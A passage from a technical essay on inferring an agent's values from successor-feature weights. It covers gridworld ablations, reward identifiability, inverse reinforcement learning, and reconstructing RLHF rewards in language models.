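The other claims are strongest for agents built around known features. Alegre and colleagues write generalized policy improvement as a function of two inputs, the state and the weight vector w. The agent multiplies its stored successor features by w before every action, so anyone can work out in advance how changing w will affect its choices.

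Suppose a gridworld agent has stored two policies, the careful one, which eats only apples in the thicket, and one that eats only poison there. The weight on apples is fixed at 1, and the weight on poison is x. In the thicket, the best stored value for eating an apple is the larger of 4 and 1 + 3x, and for eating poison it is the larger of 3 + x and 4x. The agent should therefore eat apples if x is below 1 and poison if x is above 1. Raising x from −1 to 0.9 should not change what it eats, but raising it to 1.1 should make it switch from apples to poison. If an experiment confirms both predictions, the result is hard to explain unless the agent acts on its weights.

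Such predictions can be reliable even for weights that nobody considered during training. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a guarantee for estimating a fixed policy's successor features from one recorded trajectory that holds even if someone picks the weights after seeing the data. This is possible because an error in ψ changes the value by at most the largest error in any entry times the sum of the absolute weights. If every entry is accurate to within 0.1, the weights (1, −1) give values accurate to within 0.2, as does any other weight vector whose absolute entries sum to 2. The guarantee covers only the value of that policy, not the choice of a better one for the new weights.

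There is also a good argument for calling these weights the agent's values, since they seem to do everything a preference would have to do in such a simple machine. Decision theory separates beliefs, which predict what will happen, from preferences, which rank the outcomes. In this agent, ψ makes the predictions and w ranks them, and changing w changes what the agent pursues without changing its stored predictions.

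The argument has a gap, though. In Barreto and colleagues' example where the weights are market prices, raising a price changes what the agent produces in the same way, but the price is a fact about the market. So the experiment shows that the agent acts as if it wants more of something, but not whether it wants that thing for its own sake or for what it brings.

Predicting what an agent will do in new situations also takes more than w. Ollivier describes the promise of successor features as solving new tasks in a fixed environment, but the environment can change. Suppose all the apples in the thicket turn poisonous overnight. The careful agent still has (4, 0) stored for going right, so it goes right and eats poison until it relearns its successor features. Someone who read only the weights (1, −1) would predict that it goes to the orchard, where it could still earn 2, because going right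 would now earn −2. Someone who watched only its behaviour might conclude that it likes poison. Both would be wrong because they ignored the agent's outdated predictions.

Some agents use their values only during training, to improve a separate policy network, and then use only that network to choose actions. Editing w in such an agent does not affect its actions until training resumes, unless the policy network also takes w as an input.

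### What zeroing a weight removes

Researchers often find out what part of a network does by ablating it, meaning they set it to zero and watch what changes. If the part is a single entry of w, the result depends on the basis. The table shows the reward that remains after an ablation in each of the gridworld's two bases.

| Weight set to zero | Reward left, features (apple, poison) | Reward left, features (apple − 2 × poison, poison) |
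|---|---|---|
| none | apple − poison | apple − poison |
| the weight on the first feature | −poison | poison |
| the weight on the second feature | apple | apple − 2 × poison |

Agents with the two sets of features act alike before the ablation, but without the weight on the first feature, one avoids poison and the other seeks it.

Removing the weight on the second feature can be just as misleading. Suppose the agents choose between a basket with three apples and two poisonous berries and a basket with two apples. With the full reward, the baskets are worth 1 and 2, so both agents take the two apples. Without the second weight, the agent with the features apple and poison values the baskets at 3 and 2 and switches to the first basket. The other agent values them at −1 and 2 and still takes the two apples. An experimenter would report that the weight on the poison feature matters to one agent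 and not to the other.

Agents with a policy index have the same problem. In Touati and Ollivier's ring of twelve states, the index for state 3 is (0, 1). Zeroing the first entry has no effect, and zeroing the second leaves the agent with no target. Rotating the circle by a sixth of a turn changes the index to about (−0.87, 0.5). Zeroing the first entry now sends the agent to state 1, and zeroing the second sends it to state 4.

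An experimenter can avoid this by deciding on the new reward first and then finding the weights for it. For example, making the agent indifferent to poison requires raising the reward for each poisonous berry by 1. Regressing this change in reward on the features gives Δw, the change in the weights. The new weights are (1, 0) for the features "apple" and "poison", and (1, 2) for the features "apple − 2 × poison" and "poison". Both sets of weights give the reward "apple", so both agents now take the first basket.

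The regression's residual also shows whether the edit is possible. If the experimenter wants to change the reward only for poison berries at the start, the residual will be large, because neither set of features distinguishes them from poison berries in the thicket. If the agent has a policy index, the experimenter has to change it along with the weights.

### Weights fitted to a network that has none

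Many trained networks have no weight vector to edit. Suppose an ordinary deep Q-network has learned the careless policy's values in the gridworld. An analyst chooses apple and poison as features, computes ψ for that policy and regresses the network's Q-values on ψ. The fit is perfect, with weights (1, −1).

The fit is informative because it could have failed. If the network's values had included a penalty for rotten apples, no weights on apple and poison would have matched them. But the two weights exist only in the analyst's notes, so changing them has no effect on the agent. And if the analyst could have chosen any features after seeing the Q-values, the fit would have been certain to succeed, because the induced features turn any Q-function into a successor-feature decomposition.

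Researchers who look for other kinds of information inside networks have faced the same difficulty. They train a probe, a small function that uses the network's internal activations to predict something a person understands. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that restricting the probe to simple functions, usually linear ones, keeps the result from being trivial, and that changing the activations and watching the output tests whether the network uses the information. *General agents contain world models* (2025) likewise describes how researchers establish a feature's causal role by changing it and checking that the agent acts as if the world had changed.

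*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of such evidence. The researchers used probes to find an agent's plans in its activations, then changed the activations to make the agent carry out plans they had chosen. In the third layer, interventions on the agent's own route succeeded 98.8% of the time with trained probes and 27.8% with random ones. Interventions on a box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time with trained probes and 4.1% with random ones. The effect was smaller in the first layer, where box interventions succeeded 56.2% of the time with trained probes and 31.5% with random ones, so the 56.2% alone would overstate what the trained probes contributed.

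A plan depends on both predictions and rewards, so these interventions do not isolate a reward. A test for a reward would have to change the value of poison while leaving the predictions alone. If the reward for poison rises by δ and the policy stays the same, each Q-value should rise by δ times the poison entry of ψ. For the careless policy, Q-values should rise by δ for going left and 2δ for going right, stay the same in the orchard, and rise in the thicket by 2δ for eating an apple and 3δ for eating poison. An edit that raised only the value of the action "eat poison" would fail this test, because it would have changed the network's tendency to take one action rather than its estimate of what poison is worth.

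### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

An observer who sees only behaviour cannot run this test, and perfect features do not fully make up for that. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions remain possible given an unlimited supply of data, for many kinds of data. The table applies four of their results to the gridworld, with rewards that depend only on the state and action. "Noisily rational" refers to the exponential model of choice that Filos and colleagues use, with a known amount of noise.

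| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that remain possible | Weights on apple and poison that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and its exact Q-values | none | (1, −1) |
| The choice probabilities of a noisily rational agent | potential-based shaping | (1 + k, −1 + k) for any k |
| Which actions are optimal in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | any with a higher weight on apple than on poison |
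| The path of an optimal agent | also most changes in states it never visits | the same |

Successor features show where the second row comes from. Let c(s) assign a vector of d numbers to each state, and add it to the successor features of every action in that state:

ψ̃(s, a) = ψ(s, a) + c(s)

By the Bellman equation, these are the successor features of

φ̃(s, a) = φ(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

The new Q-values are ψᵀw + c(s)ᵀw, so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount. This is ordinary shaping, which changes the reward but not the agent's choices. Each feature can be shaped differently, so φ̃ and φ need not have the same span.

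Knowing φ removes most of this freedom, because the shaped reward must still be a weighted sum of the known features. The gridworld has three states, so its shaping functions form a three-dimensional space, but only one direction in that space can be written in terms of apple and poison. Moving in that direction adds the same reward k for everything the agent eats, which raises every Q-value by 4k and leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Starting from the weights (1, −1), k = 1 gives (2, 0) and k = 2 gives (3, 1), so even a positive weight on poison can produce the same behaviour without a change of basis.

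An observer could tell these weights apart if the gridworld also had a door from the start to an empty room, where the agent eats nothing and stays forever. Going through the door is worth 0 for every k, while the other two actions are worth 4k more than before. If the agent follows the careful policy after its first move, going right is worth 4 more than the door with weights (1, −1), and 12 more with (3, 1). A noisily rational agent with weights (1, −1) would therefore use the door more often than one with (3, 1). *General agents contain world models* cites a general form of this point, that an observer can fully determine a reward only from optimal policies in several environments.

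Two sets of weights can also give the same expected rewards in one environment and different ones in another. Suppose an agent's only food comes from a box that contains an apple half the time and poison otherwise. Weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on apple and poison both give opening the box an expected reward of 0. If every box later contains poison, the first set gives −1 and the second +1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, a reward learned from Q-values in one environment is essentially unconstrained wherever a second environment has different transitions.

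An observer learns even less about an agent's values from its path than from its policy. If the careful agent never visits the orchard, an orchard apple could have its own reward, with any value below 5/3, and the agent's first move would still be optimal. The observer learns only an upper limit on that reward, as with the agent that never meets poison.

### Assumptions about rationality

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. If that assumption is wrong, the observer can infer the wrong values. For example, the careless policy eats poison in the thicket two-thirds of the time, although poison has a reward of −1. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would set the ratio of apples to poison, 1/2, equal to exp(w₁ − w₂), get w₁ − w₂ = −0.69, and conclude that the agent prefers poison.

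Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For any given policy, the reward could be zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores it. It could be 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Or it could be the negative of that, with a planner that takes the lowest.

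Simplicity alone may not identify the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the reward and planner, and prove that these three explanations are among the simplest in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Reversing the signs of the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length. In successor-feature terms, an agent that maximizes ψᵀw with weights (1, −1) acts exactly like one that minimizes it with weights (−1, 1). Unlike a change of basis, this sign reversal also reverses the reward readout. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, based mostly on how many biases affect human decisions and how much people disagree about them.

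The problem is smaller for an agent whose code we can read. If the code takes the action with the highest ψᵀw, we can rule out the minimizing explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider reading an agent's code, using the example of Alice, a poker player who calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that his cards are better. Different programs for these two players would make the same call. We could tell which player Alice is by reading her program, but only if variables with names such as "card estimate" mean what they appear to mean. Likewise, a person has to check that a feature labelled "poison" responds to poison and to nothing else.

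How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that imitating an agent doesn't require knowing its true intentions, but understanding it does. They also argue that no model of human choice will ever be completely accurate, so researchers need to know how much error the inference can tolerate. An experiment they cite found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce them.

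### Inferring other agents' weights

ψΦ-learning, the method of Filos and colleagues, shows how far inference from behaviour can go when its assumptions are roughly right. Besides the demonstrators' actions, the learner receives rewards for a task of its own and predicts them with the features that all the agents share, which ties the features to at least one known reward.

The inferred rewards were tested by training a new agent on them and measuring its return on the true task, on a scale where 1 is the return of an agent trained on the true reward. The new agent scored 0.92 at a simulated roundabout, compared with 0.77 for another method that infers an explicit reward. The scores were 0.77 and 0.73 in a grid with coloured coins, and 0.35 and 0.31 in a game of collecting fruit, where copying the demonstrators' actions directly did about as well. Each score is an average of three runs. The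 roundabout result is good evidence that the inferred reward leads to the right behaviour there. However, a high return cannot confirm the weights themselves, because a reward that differs from the true one by shaping, or by a positive factor, has the same best policy.

The learned features in the coin grid look more interpretable. Three of the four responded most strongly to red, green and yellow coins respectively, although the fourth also responded to yellow. Filos and colleagues encouraged this separation with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty made the method less sensitive to the number of features but did not substantially affect its performance. So features that mix the colours may work about as well, and an observer cannot tell from good performance which kind a run has learned.

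The learner also faced four new tasks in which red and green coins each carried a reward or a penalty. Before any practice, it earned the maximum only when both coins were rewarded, and scored −0.4 when both carried a penalty. After one episode it reached the maximum on all four tasks, whereas an imitation method needed 100 episodes. The learner found its new weights by regression on the rewards it saw, so this is evidence that the features span the new rewards, but not evidence about the demonstrators' preferences.

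The most direct evidence about the demonstrators comes from unseen roundabout data, where the method predicted about 95% of their actions after the learner had also practised tasks of its own. Plain imitation predicted little more than 80%. Learning from its own rewards therefore improved the learner's model of others, which suggests that the shared features captured something real about the task.

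The theorem by Filos and colleagues assumes noisily rational demonstrators and determines each reward only up to shaping and a positive factor. The factor is undetermined because of the noise. A demonstrator with weights (1, −1) behaves just like one with weights (2, −2) whose choices are twice as noisy, so the length of a weight vector combines how much an agent cares with how consistently it chooses. One demonstrator in the fruit game picked its actions at random. The model can fit that behaviour only by giving every action in a state the same value, which treats the agent as indifferent although it had no goal to infer.

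### Reading rewards and goals out of recent systems

Researchers now apply the same kind of inference to language models. Many of these models are trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward based on people's judgments to change how the model responds. *IR³* (2026) tries to reconstruct that reward by comparing a model before and after RLHF. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the trained model with several from the original and trains a reward network to pick out the trained model's response. The method assumes that RLHF multiplied the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. If the trained model gives one response to a prompt four times as often as before and another half as often, their rewards differ by ln 8, or about 2.1.

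This reward describes how training changed the model's behavior. If the original model already avoided insults and the trained model avoids them equally often, the reconstructed reward contains no penalty for insults. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, just as adding c(s) to a state's Q-values did in the gridworld. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy.

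*Learning from Failures* (2025) also reconstructs rewards from models trained with RLHF. It criticizes earlier methods for treating all pairs of preferred and rejected responses alike, and instead gives failures a special role in learning the reward, which it claims makes the result sharper and less ambiguous. That is plausible where the ambiguity comes from having too few informative pairs, but no choice of pairs can separate two rewards that rank every pair identically.

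*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovers both features and weights that change over time. Its experiment expresses the recovered weights in a suitable basis, then standardizes them to remove differences in shift and scale, before plotting them against the true weights. Any comparison of weights would need this step. The plot can show whether a preference grew or shrank, but not whether the agent liked or disliked something, because standardizing removes the zero point.

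An agent's goals can also be studied without trying to recover a reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes that decode its beliefs about the environment and its multi-step plans. It evaluates the agent's actions against the decoded beliefs. This helps with cases like the thicket that turned poisonous overnight, where the agent's goal had not changed but its predictions were wrong. The agent's activations contain broader spatial information and longer plans before it reasons, and mainly information about the next action afterwards. The probes recover something closer to ψ than to w, so they can show that an agent acts sensibly given its beliefs, but not how it weighs apples against poison.

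*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because behavioural tests depend on a prior choice of what counts as a goal and an agent, and probes depend on what internal states are taken to mean. The gridworld supports part of this, since somebody has to choose the features and the model of rationality, and both choices affect the answer. But once those choices are explicit, some statements no longer depend on the observer. Anyone who accepts what counts as an apple and a poisonous berry will find the same reward readout for each in every basis, and will see the same change in behaviour after the same edit.

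### Wordings that do not depend on the basis

A claim about an agent's values should therefore name events, choices or edits rather than entries of w. For example, one can report an exchange rate, the number of extra apples that make up for one poisonous berry, instead of the weight on poison. For the reward apple − poison, this rate is 1 whether the weights are (1, −1) or (1, 1), and multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change it. Measuring the rate from behaviour requires choices in which the total amount of food varies, such as whether to take the door to the empty room.

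Tests that edit a reward need control edits of the same size. The length of Δw depends on the basis, so ΔwᵀC_ρΔw, the average squared change in the reward over the data, is a better measure of size.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "On these data, the agent's reward readout is 1 for an apple and −1 for poison." | φ and w, labelled examples of both events, and the average and largest residual |
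| "The agent estimates that going right is worth 2 more than going left." | its Q-values at the start, and the policy they describe |
| "If the reward for poison rose from −1 to 2, the agent would eat poison in the thicket." | an edit of the whole readout, a run of the edited agent, and control edits |
| "The agent accepts a poisonous berry only for more than one extra apple." | choices among varied amounts of both foods, and a tested model of how the agent chooses |
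| "The agent's behaviour does not show whether it minds poison." | a record showing that the agent never had to choose between poison and something it would give up |
| "The agent disvalues poison." | consistent exchange rates in several environments, accurate predictions in each, and a test of whether poison matters for its own sake |

The test in the last row has to distinguish the agent's ends from its means. If the agent avoids poison only because poison makes it too slow to reach apples, it should stop avoiding poison in an environment where poison doesn't slow it down, once it has had time to learn this. For the agent whose weights are market prices, the corresponding test is to change the prices. If the weights change with them, the weights describe what the goods can earn, and evidence of the agent's values has to come from what it does with the money.
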